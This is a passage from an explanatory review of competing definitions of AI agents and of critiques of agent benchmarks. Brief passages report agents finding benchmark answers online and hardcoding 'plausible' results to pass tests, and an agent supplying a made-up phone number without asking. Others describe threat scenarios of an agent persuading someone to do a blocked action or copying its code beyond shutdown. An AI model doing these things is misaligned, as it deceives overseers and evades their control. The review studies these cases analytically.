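| Make activity legible | Showing the user the system's reasoning and a record of its actions | System deployer | Independent execution |
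| Monitor automatically | Using a second AI system to check the first | System deployer or user | Independent execution |
| Make actions attributable | Linking an agent to an accountable person or company | System deployer | None |
| Keep the system interruptible | Making sure that people can shut it down safely | All three parties and whoever runs the hardware | Independent execution and environmental complexity |

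Evaluation gets harder as goals and environments become more complex, because an agent may need to take a long series of correct actions. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time. Its chance of getting four steps in a row right is about 66% (0.9⁴). Shavit and colleagues describe a deployer that tested an agent's information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Such tests can find a weak step, but they don't show that the agent will combine the steps reliably.

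Default behaviours fill gaps in the user's instructions. Users don't want to list all their preferences to get help with a cake, so the system needs background assumptions, such as that users would rather not spend money. Chan and colleagues call the underlying problem underspecification. OpenAI's definition has no component for it, though adaptability comes closest.

Attributability has no match. It is meant for cases such as a criminal using an agent to defraud a stranger, where the victim needs to identify the criminal. The victim could have the same need if the criminal used a very simple program.

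Four of the seven practices mainly make up for a lack of human supervision. Directness of impact, from Chan and colleagues' list, would have justified them just as well as independent execution does.

Competence also matters when Shavit and colleagues discuss how the practices could fail. If a deployer blocks an action, an agent could email someone and persuade them to do it instead. An agent might also copy its code to a place where its operators can't shut it down. An incompetent agent is unlikely to manage either, however much access it has. People may also come to depend on a capable system so heavily that turning it off would be too disruptive, as with an electricity grid.

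### What the definition is for

In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues write that many or all of the practices apply under many other definitions of agents and agency. This seems right, since all seven practices would still make sense if an agent were defined as "a system that takes actions through tools."

The definition therefore doesn't determine which practices belong on the list, but it keeps consciousness and human likeness out of the discussion. Readers can also use it to see what to watch for, since progress on the four components may call for extra precautions and make some existing ones less effective. The definition is useful for describing this trend, but that doesn't require four separate components.

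The footnote is less useful to anyone who wants to enforce the practices. Shavit and colleagues hope that the practices will inform regulation, contracts, insurance and courts' views of how much care each party should take. But an insurer that required a record of actions from every "agentic system" would still have to decide which customers the requirement covers. A chatbot that answers difficult questions on law, tax and medicine has considerable goal complexity in OpenAI's sense but little directness of impact, because people decide whether to act on its answers. Customers would reasonably want to know which definition applies.

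OpenAI's wording has changed too. The company later described agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (quoted by Lassiter and Bent), with no mention of complexity or adaptability.

### Should the term have a cut-off?

Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, and they expected progress on every component of agenticness. A line drawn in 2023 would probably have needed to move within a year or two. Having no cutoff also suits practices that apply to individual actions. A deployer doesn't have to decide whether the whole system is an agent before requiring approval for payments but not for calendar searches.

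The paper by Shavit and colleagues was also an early contribution to the debate, so a firm threshold would have been premature. It poses more than thirty open questions and makes no strong recommendations on how to structure accountability. Alongside it, OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the impacts and safety of agentic systems. Several later writers accepted the graded approach. Benthall and Clark call the definition useful, and *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), the Princeton critique of agent evaluation, also favours a spectrum.

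The main difficulty is that people still need a cut-off and tend to supply their own. Shavit and colleagues themselves use the phrase "agentic AI systems" only for systems with a high degree of agenticness, but do not specify how high. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) adopts nearly the same four components but treats the scale as a threshold, concluding that ChatGPT alone "would not be considered agentic".

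A label with no cut-off can also mislead buyers. *Lost in Definition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the label "agentic" is so broad that organisations may buy systems that don't match their needs and overlook the risks. Sellers could avoid this by stating how agentic a product is, but OpenAI's paper compares pairs of systems within each component and provides no scale for measuring agenticness.

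Benthall and Clark object instead that hard environments and autonomy don't distinguish agentic AI in practice. A robot that explored the deep sea alone and collected unknown creatures would rate highly on OpenAI's components, but businesses wouldn't call it agentic AI. They use the term for a way of delivering software that takes several connected steps within a company's operations. Benthall and Clark's account may well describe the market better, but it is less suitable for a governance paper, because a system can cause the same harm whether or not it works inside a business.

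Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a system becomes agentic through a change in structure, when developers put a model in a loop and connect it to tools, and they reject the idea of autonomy as a sliding scale. On their view, a small, older model is "highly agentic" if it runs in a loop and can change a database, while even the most advanced model has no agency if it only produces text. They criticize official bodies, including the G7, for confusing a model's capability with the system around it.

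It also applies to OpenAI's definition, especially to goal complexity. The paper's example of greater goal complexity is a system that answers questions about programming and law, even though the paper's introduction contrasts agentic systems with question-answering models. It is also much easier to check whether a system runs in a loop with tools than whether its goals are complex. But checking for a loop can't entirely replace degrees of agenticness. An assistant that can only read a calendar and one that can empty a bank account may both run in loops, and Osmond and Jego's phrase "highly agentic" implies that some systems are more agentic than others.

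## Who decides the next step: Anthropic's workflows and agents (2024)

Osmond and Jego were not the first to define agents by how developers build them. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang had already drawn a line based on control flow. They had noticed that Anthropic's customers used "agent" in different ways. Some meant fully autonomous systems that work for long periods with a range of tools, while others meant systems that follow steps a programmer has laid down. Schluntz and Zhang call all of these "agentic systems" and divide them into two classes:

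- Workflows are systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths".
- Agents are systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and so keep control over how they accomplish a task.

Anthropic therefore uses "agentic" more broadly than "agent". Under its definitions, a program that always writes marketing copy and then translates it is an agentic system but not an agent.

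### From a single call to an agent loop

Workflows and agents are both built from what Schluntz and Zhang call the augmented LLM, a language model that can retrieve information, call tools and store things in memory. In a blog post also titled *Building effective agents*, the software developer Willison wrote that he had seen people call an augmented LLM by itself an "agent", which never felt right to him.

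Schluntz and Zhang describe five workflow patterns, which leave different amounts to a model:

| Pattern | Example | What the code fixes | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Write marketing copy, then translate it | Every step and its order | Only the content of each step |
| Routing | Sort customer queries into general questions, refunds and technical support | The branches and what happens on each | Which branch a query takes |
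| Parallelization | Have several prompts check the same code for security flaws | The number of calls and how to combine the results | Only the content of each result |
| Orchestrator-workers | Change several files in a software project | One planning call, then one call for each subtask | What the subtasks are and how many there are |
| Evaluator-optimizer | Draft and revise a literary translation | The alternation between drafting and criticism | Whether the draft needs another round |

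An agent instead runs the agent loop. It starts with a command from a person or a discussion between them, and once the task is clear, the model plans and acts by itself. It can pause for human feedback at a checkpoint or when it gets stuck, and developers often add a stopping condition, such as a limit on the number of cycles. By this definition, a chatbot that searches the web in such a loop is also an agent, even if its user can't see the loop.

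Users often can't tell which kind of system they are using. In *Introduction to Agents*, a guide from Google, Blount, Gulli and colleagues (2025) describe a customer-support agent that is asked "Where is my order #12345?" The model makes a plan, looks up the order, uses the tracking number to query the carrier and reports that the parcel is out for delivery. A workflow with the same steps written in advance by a programmer could give the customer the same reply. The two systems would behave differently only when something unexpected happened. If the order number didn't exist, the model might search by the customer's name, while the workflow could do only what its programmer had planned for.

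### Two workflows that resemble agents

In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a central model breaks a task into subtasks, gives each one to another model and combines the results. Schluntz and Zhang recommend it when nobody can predict the subtasks, which is close to their reason for using agents. Their examples also overlap, since they list coding products that change many files as a use of orchestrator-workers and name coding as one of the two most promising uses of agents.

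The sample code in Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) helps to explain why the pattern still counts as a workflow. A program receives a request for a description of an eco-friendly water bottle and proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the orchestrator model to break the task into two or three approaches.
2. The model returns a list. In the published run, it chose a technical description, an emotional one about lifestyle and a practical one about everyday benefits.
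3. The program goes through the list and calls a worker model once for each item.
4. It collects the texts and stops.

The model decides the subtasks and the number of calls that follow. The code doesn't enforce the limit of three, so a list of twenty items would lead to twenty calls. But the programmer wrote no path for the workers' output to return to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator couldn't request a new description if one turned out badly.

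The evaluator-optimizer pattern does contain a loop. One model writes a draft, a second model (the evaluator) criticises it, and they repeat these steps until the evaluator is satisfied. A model can therefore decide when the loop ends, but the code still fixes the order of the steps, so the evaluator can only stop the loop or request another draft.

In both patterns, the model's output affects how many steps the program takes, but the code decides what kind of step comes next. Routing fits this explanation less well because the model chooses the next step, although only once and from a short list. LangChain's definition, which requires only that a model decide an application's control flow, would arguably make a router an agent.

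A developer can turn a workflow into an agent gradually, so the line between them isn't sharp. Suppose the evaluator could also send a draft to a fact-checker, and a later version could search the web or ask the user a question. The model would control more of the sequence with each addition, and Schluntz and Zhang don't specify when the workflow would become an agent. In *Anthropic thinks you should build agents like this*, the developer Pocock found their distinction helpful but wrote that it still felt "like a gradient".

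The answer also depends on which part of the program one looks at. Schluntz and Zhang assume that every model call in their patterns has access to tools. A worker could therefore search, read the results and search again before replying, which would make it an agent inside a workflow. An agent could also contain a workflow, such as a fixed translation routine that it uses as a tool.

It makes sense to classify a whole system by its outermost program, which receives the request and returns the final result. If that program repeatedly lets a model choose the next action after seeing the last result, the system is an agent. Anthropic's Research feature, which Willison discusses in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, meets this test. Its lead model plans the research and starts other agents to search in parallel, much as an orchestrator would, but it does this through tool calls in a loop,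 so it can read what they find and start more. Early versions started 50 agents for simple queries.

### When a model writes the code path

The 2024 definition is harder to apply to a newer feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* (Tuggle and Chan, 2026) explains how Claude Code can write a script that coordinates other agents and pass it to separate software to run. In one example, a user who wanted to check ten claims in a fictional company's letter to investors asked for one agent to extract the claims, one to check each claim against the source documents, one to challenge each confirmation and one to write a report. Claude then wrote a 152-line script to coordinate them.

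Tuggle and Chan compare dynamic workflows with other ways of organising the work by asking who or what determines the next step. Claude decides turn by turn when it delegates tasks directly, whereas a script determines what runs next in a dynamic workflow.

The script fits the 2024 definition of a workflow because its path is set before the run starts. But Claude wrote that path only moments earlier and typically relaunches the script if a stage fails. Each worker is a full agent with its own tools. The system is therefore an agent at the top level, a workflow in the middle and a group of agents at the bottom.

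Schluntz and Zhang could assume that a programmer had written the "predefined" path. Anyone who relies on their definition now also needs to ask who wrote the path and when. A script written by a model may run for the first time before any person has seen it. If the user saves it and runs it again next month, it is an ordinary workflow that people have had time to read and correct.

### What control flow leaves out

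Schluntz and Zhang call their distinction "architectural". It concerns only how the parts of a program fit together, not what the system can affect, what it has permission to do or whether anyone supervises it.

If the shop builds its refund program as a workflow, one model call reads the customer's request, another checks whether it meets the refund policy, and the code then makes the payment. By Anthropic's definition, the program still isn't an agent if the shop drops approval and nobody checks the payments. A system that sorts holiday photos into albums and chooses each step itself is an agent, even if the owner has to confirm every step.

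Supervision can also change while the architecture stays the same. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Claude Code runs an agent loop in either case, so both kinds of session are classified the same way under a definition based on control flow.

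How independently a system acts also doesn't indicate how much is at stake. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from its customers' systems for risk and autonomy, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine checks of system health averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The ratings are a model's rough judgments, and Anthropic picked these examples from the extremes of its data. They show that more autonomous actions can be less risky, but not how often this happens.

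These omissions are reasonable in a guide for engineers, who mainly need to choose a design. Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows, which are predictable and consistent, for well-defined tasks, and agents for open-ended problems where a programmer can't specify the steps in advance. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. In general, Schluntz and Zhang advise using the simplest design that works, which may be a single model call.

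Willison quotes figures that Anthropic later published on this choice. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as chats, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. On an internal research test, a multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, so the extra tokens may be worthwhile for valuable tasks.

Schluntz and Zhang recommend extensive testing in isolated environments and warn that developers need some trust in the model's decisions. This safety advice is for people who have already decided to build an agent, and it is not part of the definition of one.

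### How Google and OpenAI drew the line

Three months before Anthropic's guide, the Google whitepaper *Agents* (Wiesinger, Marlow and Vuskovic, 2024) defined an agent as an application that tries to achieve a goal by "observing the world and acting upon it" with its tools. This is close to the textbook definition, and AI Hero points out in *Google's Introduction To Agents Is GREAT* that a thermostat would also meet it.

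The whitepaper covers only agents built on generative models, which excludes the thermostat. Such an agent has a language model that makes the decisions, a set of tools, and an "orchestration layer", which is a cycle of taking in information, reasoning and acting. Wiesinger and colleagues say this cycle can be as simple as a calculation with decision rules. A program that runs a model in a loop under fixed rules could therefore be an agent under Google's definition but a workflow under Anthropic's.

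Google's wording had moved closer to Anthropic's by November 2025. Blount and colleagues write that an agent is "not simply an AI model in a static workflow", and their short definition is "LMs in a loop with tools to accomplish an objective". They sort systems into levels, from a model without tools at level 0 to a system that creates new tools or agents for itself at level 4. A model that uses a search tool to look up last night's baseball score counts as an agent at level 1. Schluntz and Zhang might call the same system an augmented model, at least if it makes only one search.

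OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) also defines agents by control flow, rather than by the complex goals in OpenAI's 2023 definition. To count as an agent, an application must use a language model to control how the work proceeds, which excludes simple chatbots and programs that only classify the sentiment of a text. The model must also be able to recognise when the work is complete, and it must choose its tools as it goes.

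OpenAI and Anthropic use "workflow" differently. For OpenAI, a workflow is any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, such as booking a restaurant table, and an agent is a system that carries out workflows independently. A developer using OpenAI's definitions can therefore call a product an agent that runs workflows without meaning that anyone fixed the steps in advance.

The companies also classify similar designs differently. In one of OpenAI's examples, a "triage" agent reads a customer's question about an order and hands the conversation to an agent that specialises in orders. OpenAI calls this a multi-agent system. Anthropic's routing example also sorts customer-service queries, but Anthropic calls it a workflow. The difference has some technical basis, since OpenAI's specialist agents have their own tools and can hand the conversation back. But a buyer comparing two such products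 by their labels could easily overestimate how much they differ.

OpenAI's sample code raises a different difficulty. In one run, someone asks an agent for the capital of the USA. The model can reply without calling a tool, so this run would probably look just like a chatbot's answer. The system is an agent because of what its model could have done, which an inspector could not learn from a record of the conversation alone.

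### A settled meaning among developers

By September 2025, developers seemed to be converging on a definition. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) proposed that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He had previously collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which an AI model sorted into 13 groups. His wording resembles that of Anthropic's Hannah Moran, who described agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a developer conference that May, as reported by Willison (2025).

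In Willison's version, the goal implies that the loop eventually stops. He decided against requiring a user to set the goal, because one model can now set goals for another. His short definition doesn't specify who controls the loop, so it could seem to include an evaluator-optimizer workflow whose drafting model searches the web, but his explanation makes clear that he means the agent loop, in which the model requests each action.

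Willison claims agreement only among people who build with language models. He notes that business audiences often understand agents as replacements for human staff, and he calls OpenAI the biggest source of confusion he knows of. OpenAI has used several definitions. Its *Building agents*, for developers new to the subject, defines an agent as an AI system with instructions, guardrails and tools for acting on a user's behalf. *A business leader's guide to working with agents*, for managers, describes a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently" within limits set by people.

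People can seem to disagree about the state of AI when they are only using different definitions. In October 2025, one day after Willison accepted 2025 as the year of agents, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that agents would take about a decade to work properly. Karpathy was thinking of something like an employee or intern who keeps learning on the job, whereas Willison meant models that run tools in a loop.

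### Anthropic's definition for measurement

In its 2026 study of how customers use agents, Anthropic left control flow out of the definition. It defined an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions", such as running code, calling outside services and sending messages to other agents.

Anthropic made the change because it often can't tell whether a customer's code or the model chose the next step. It can see the requests that customers' software sends to its models, but little of the software itself, and it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. Tool calls are visible, so the researchers counted those instead.

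The 2026 definition is considerably wider than the 2024 one. A program that follows a fixed path and has the model make one tool call is a workflow in the 2024 guide but an agent in the 2026 study. Anthropic describes its definition as compatible with Willison's. The two are compatible in that every agent under Willison's definition has tools, but a system can have tools without running them in a loop.

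Anthropic treats autonomy as a separate matter, calling it "an emergent characteristic of a deployment" because it depends on the model, the user and the product together. The researchers can therefore include a system first and ask afterwards how independently it works, but "agent" no longer indicates much independence. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and the true share may be lower because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

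### Selling automation as agents

Software vendors have a commercial reason to prefer broad definitions. In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) complained of "agent washing", in which vendors rebrand existing products that lack substantial agentic capabilities. Its examples were AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation, which is software that follows a script to carry out routine office tasks. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real".

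Gartner's announcement doesn't list these vendors or include a test for whether a capability is substantial, so outsiders can't check the figure. The figure would also depend heavily on the definition of an agent. A vendor that added a language model with one tool to its old automation product would be selling an agent by Anthropic's 2026 wording, but not by Willison's if the program never returned the tool's result to the model.

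Gartner also judged that many uses sold as agentic didn't need agents. It advised companies to use agents for work that requires decisions, ordinary automation for routine processes and assistants for simple retrieval. This is close to Schluntz and Zhang's advice to prefer the simplest design. A buyer can therefore lose money on a genuine agent if the work doesn't need one, as well as on a relabelled chatbot.

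Anthropic's marketing is less strict than its engineering guide. *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for businesses, repeats the contrast between predefined code paths and dynamic control. But its list of uses for agents includes a Thomson Reuters product that processes contracts and tax documents, and it doesn't specify whether the model or the code chooses the next step. Vendors can also use Anthropic's 2024 vocabulary to defend themselves against Gartner's complaint. Because "agentic systems" include workflows, a company can truthfully describe two model calls in a fixed order as agentic.

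## What agent tests measure: the critique in "AI Agents That Matter" (2024)

A buyer who can't tell what a product does from the label "agentic" might look at its test scores instead. Most agent tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of grading the results. In July 2024, five months before Anthropic's guide, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University published *AI Agents That Matter*, a critique of these tests. They found that some high-scoring agents were needlessly expensive and that others relied on advance information about the test's tasks.

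### Three clusters of factors

Kapoor and colleagues offer no new definition of an agent, because they thought there were already plenty. They collected the factors that make a system count as more agentic under existing definitions and sorted them into three clusters:

- Environment and goals: a system is more agentic if its environment is more complex, for example because it includes many kinds of task, several interested parties, a long time horizon or unexpected changes. Pursuing complex goals without instructions on how to reach them also counts.
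- User interface and supervision: a system is more agentic if people can instruct it in ordinary language and it acts on their behalf with little supervision.
- System design: a system is more agentic if it uses tools or planning, which includes reflecting on its own output and dividing a goal into smaller ones. It is also more agentic if a language model drives its control flow, the criterion Anthropic later adopted.

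Much of the first cluster comes from OpenAI's goal complexity and environmental complexity, and from what Chan and colleagues call underspecification. Neither OpenAI nor Chan and colleagues list instruction in ordinary language. By that criterion, AlphaGo would be less agentic, because nobody instructs it in words.

The system design cluster treats architecture as evidence of agency, while the other two clusters mostly concern what a system does and how much help it needs. By the system design standard, a program that plans and reflects counts as more agentic than one that does neither, even if it achieves no more, and the paper's first experiment found programs like this.

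### Retrying as well as reflecting

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Most problem descriptions include a few example tests, which an agent can use to check its code before final grading. Kapoor and colleagues reran three published agents that respond to a failed test in elaborate ways. LDB debugs the code, Reflexion has the model reflect on what went wrong before trying again, and LATS explores alternative solutions.

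"AI Agents That Matter" compares these agents with three much simpler programs. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure. The paper calls these programs agents too, although they would be workflows by Anthropic's criterion, since their own code decides every step.

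The averages over five runs, with the cost of attempting all 164 problems, were:

| System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming did as well as the best elaborate agent at less than half the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and did no better than a single call to GPT-4. But one elaborate agent, a version of LDB that used the cheaper GPT-3.5 for debugging, solved 91.0% of the problems for only $2.19.

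Retrying works because the program can use the example tests to decide when to stop. An agent that reflects on its mistakes also gets extra attempts, so comparing it with a single attempt can't show whether the reflection helped. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent design with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval. The single-attempt comparisons could also mislead. The LDB paper reported a score of 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, almost 15 percentage points below what Kapoor and colleagues measured, which made the improvement from debugging look much larger.

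A system can therefore plan and reflect without its performance depending on either. But the experiment doesn't show that these techniques are useless, because the best systems solved about 93% of the problems, which left little room to improve. Kapoor and colleagues thought the techniques might help on harder tasks.

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024) had already found some evidence for this in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, which tested GPT-4 on 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. GPT-4 solved 8.7% of them in a single attempt and 12.4% with Reflexion. Looking up similar solved problems raised the score to 14.3%, and adding Reflexion to the lookup raised it to 20.2%. These comparisons don't separate the effect of reflection from that of extra attempts either, so the cause of the improvement is still uncertain.

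### Why cost belongs in the results

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that agent tests should report cost as well as accuracy, since developers can often raise accuracy by paying to run a model more times. They also showed that developers can design agents to cost less. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, they chose the worked examples in an agent's prompt with both cost and accuracy in mind. Compared with a standard method of choosing examples, this cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy.

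A benchmark can also mislead buyers about what a system will cost. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels, and presents all the questions about a novel at once. In this setup, a system that retrieved only the relevant passages cost about half as much as one that processed the full text, and both answered about 68% of the questions correctly. But readers usually ask one question at a time. For a single question about a new novel, the retrieval system cost about 5 cents and the full-text system about $1.12, roughly 22 times as much.

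### Hardcoded routes through WebArena

WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab, for example, posting a question to a forum about New York City. In mid-2024 the leading agent, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next best.

STeP relied on policies that its developers wrote for tasks they knew were in the benchmark. Several tasks involve opening a Reddit user's profile, so one policy adds "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. The policy would fail if Reddit changed its addresses, but WebArena's copies of sites stay the same, so testing on them wouldn't reveal this weakness. An agent may also need dozens of such policies for one task, and even small chances of failure in each add up.

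STeP's developers aimed to combine policies for tasks known in advance, so the design suited their purpose. The score could still mislead someone choosing an agent for other websites. Kapoor and colleagues also found grading errors. In one run, the copy of Reddit blocked STeP's post because STeP had posted too often. STeP correctly concluded that it couldn't finish the task, but the grader recorded a success.

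A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show adaptability, which OpenAI's definition requires. Two agents could both complete 35.8% of the tasks, one with hardcoded policies and the other by working out how each website works, but only the second would be likely to cope with a redesigned site. The policies might even make STeP less agentic by Chan and colleagues' definition, because people specified in advance how to do part of the work.

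### What a test has to hold back

Researchers usually guard against this problem with a held-out test, which uses material that developers couldn't prepare for. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from what developers have seen. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and counted those with a suitable held-out test, or at least a stated plan to create one:

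| Level of generality | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under unchanging conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task, even if conditions change | Examples that differ from those seen | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
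| General-purpose | Tasks in many domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out test, and seven had no held-out material and no stated plan to add any. The exact counts depend on judgment, because many developers hadn't made clear how general their benchmark was meant to be, and Kapoor and colleagues had to guess. WebArena would fail either as a task-specific benchmark, which should include websites that change, or as a domain-general one, which should include unfamiliar tasks.

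These levels matter for judging breadth, a factor in both OpenAI's goal complexity and the first AI Agent Index. A benchmark score can support that judgment only if the benchmark has held-out tasks or domains. In 2024, only one of the ten benchmarks at the two most general levels had them.

### Scores with and without a person

Most evaluations in 2024 tested either a chatbot's answers or an agent working without supervision. Many people use agents with some supervision, for example by letting one draft an email but approving it before it goes out. Kapoor and colleagues thought that tests without people might therefore underestimate how useful agents are. As evidence, they cited Shi and colleagues' finding that simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

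That figure comes from just 15 problems, which Shi and colleagues picked because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had failed them with every method tried. A human tutor who had the solutions could point out mistakes, such as using the wrong algorithm, but couldn't supply specific fixes. Each model had three attempts at each problem and could write up to five versions of its code in each attempt. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems, while GPT-3.5 solved none.

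The experiment used only problems with a starting score of 0%, and few users already know the answer when they ask for help, so it doesn't show how much ordinary supervision would improve an agent. The contrast between the models is more informative. Both had scored zero on these problems when working alone, but only GPT-4 could use the advice, a difference that tests without a human would not have shown.

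Testing agents without people also complicates any definition that counts a system as more agentic if it needs less supervision. Such a test can show whether a system works alone, which is relevant to what OpenAI calls independent execution, but not whether a system that fails alone needs one hint or a complete solution.

### Agentic design and agentic performance

LATS is more agentic than warming under the system design cluster because it plans and reflects. Under OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to achieve its goals, those features don't make LATS more agentic unless they help it solve more problems. The HumanEval results can't settle which use of "agentic" is better. The paper's experiments tested particular designs on particular benchmarks, and none tested the concept of agency itself or varied how much authority a system had.

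The results count against inferring one kind of agency from the other. A separate test is needed to find out whether a product that plans, reflects and calls tools can do the job. If a system scores high, readers still need to look at its design or a record of the run to find out whether it chose its own steps.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) called for a standard framework for testing agents. Kapoor and many of the same researchers then built one, which they describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The leaderboard reports cost alongside accuracy and treats the model and its scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic that developers put around a model) as separate variables.

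Some of the results support the earlier critique. Raising reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, two combinations of model and scaffold scored within about two percentage points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

The researchers also had a language model search the records of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour. In eight cases, agents had found the benchmark's answers online. Some agents had written "plausible" results directly into their code to pass the tests. Others had made harmful mistakes, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. Accuracy scores don't separate harmful mistakes from harmless ones, so an agent that leaks a user's card details may get the same zero as one that declines to answer.

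The same records offer some support for agentic design. Agents that corrected an error partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and those that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they would have completed anyway. Still, the correlations suggest that the HumanEval result doesn't extend to every task.

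The clearest evidence that scaffolds matter came from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research by running its code. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists scores for that model of 42.2% with a scaffold made for the benchmark and 33.3% with a general-purpose one. With Claude Code as the scaffold, the same model scored 77.8% at about half the cost of the specialised scaffold. The score rose to 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand, a result they announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

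Claude Code didn't help every model. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with it and 51.1% with the specialised scaffold, according to Princeton University's *Claude Code*. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the research organisation METR, also found no advantage for two commercial scaffolds in how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. METR compared them with its own scaffolds, one of which was a simple loop of acting and seeing the result. A scaffold can therefore nearly double a model's score on one test and make no difference on another, so neither a model nor a scaffold has a fixed level of agentic performance by itself.

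### Reliability and open-ended tasks

By late 2026 the researchers had stopped adding new models to the leaderboard to concentrate on reliability, as Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* explains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for airline customer service. They ran each task five times and measured, among other things, how consistently an agent succeeded or failed:

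outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2 × success rate − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The measure is designed to exclude accuracy, so an assessor needs the accuracy figure as well.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly in 24 months, though accuracy had risen much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely in general assistance. They also varied the task conditions, much as a held-out test would. Most models performed well when the researchers renamed data fields or changed date formats, the kind of change that could break STeP's policies. Many were more sensitive to rewording, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription". Adaptability may therefore consist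 of several abilities that improve at different rates.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. This recommendation treats reliability and autonomy as separate quantities, whereas OpenAI's concept of independent execution combines them.

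Even a careful ranking depends on the testers' choices. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, how results are judged and how the held-out set is built. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, add that a badly written task can change what a test measures. If the instructions omit a file's location but the grader expects it in a certain place, the agent has to guess. The goal itself is unclear in this case, which differs from underspecification in Chan and colleagues' sense, where how to reach the goal is left open.

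Some researchers now supplement benchmarks with a few long tasks in real settings. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, in which an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision.

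People could step in during the test, and the researchers recorded five interventions. They attributed four to Apple's rules or a software crash and counted one against the agent, which had lost track of login details it already had. According to the records, the agent also gave Apple a made-up phone number without asking anyone. A single run can show that such a task is possible, but not how often an agent would complete it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the crash as a software problem was a judgment call, so the number of times the agent needed help depends partly on who classifies the interventions.

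## Separate scales and countable thresholds: proposals of 2025

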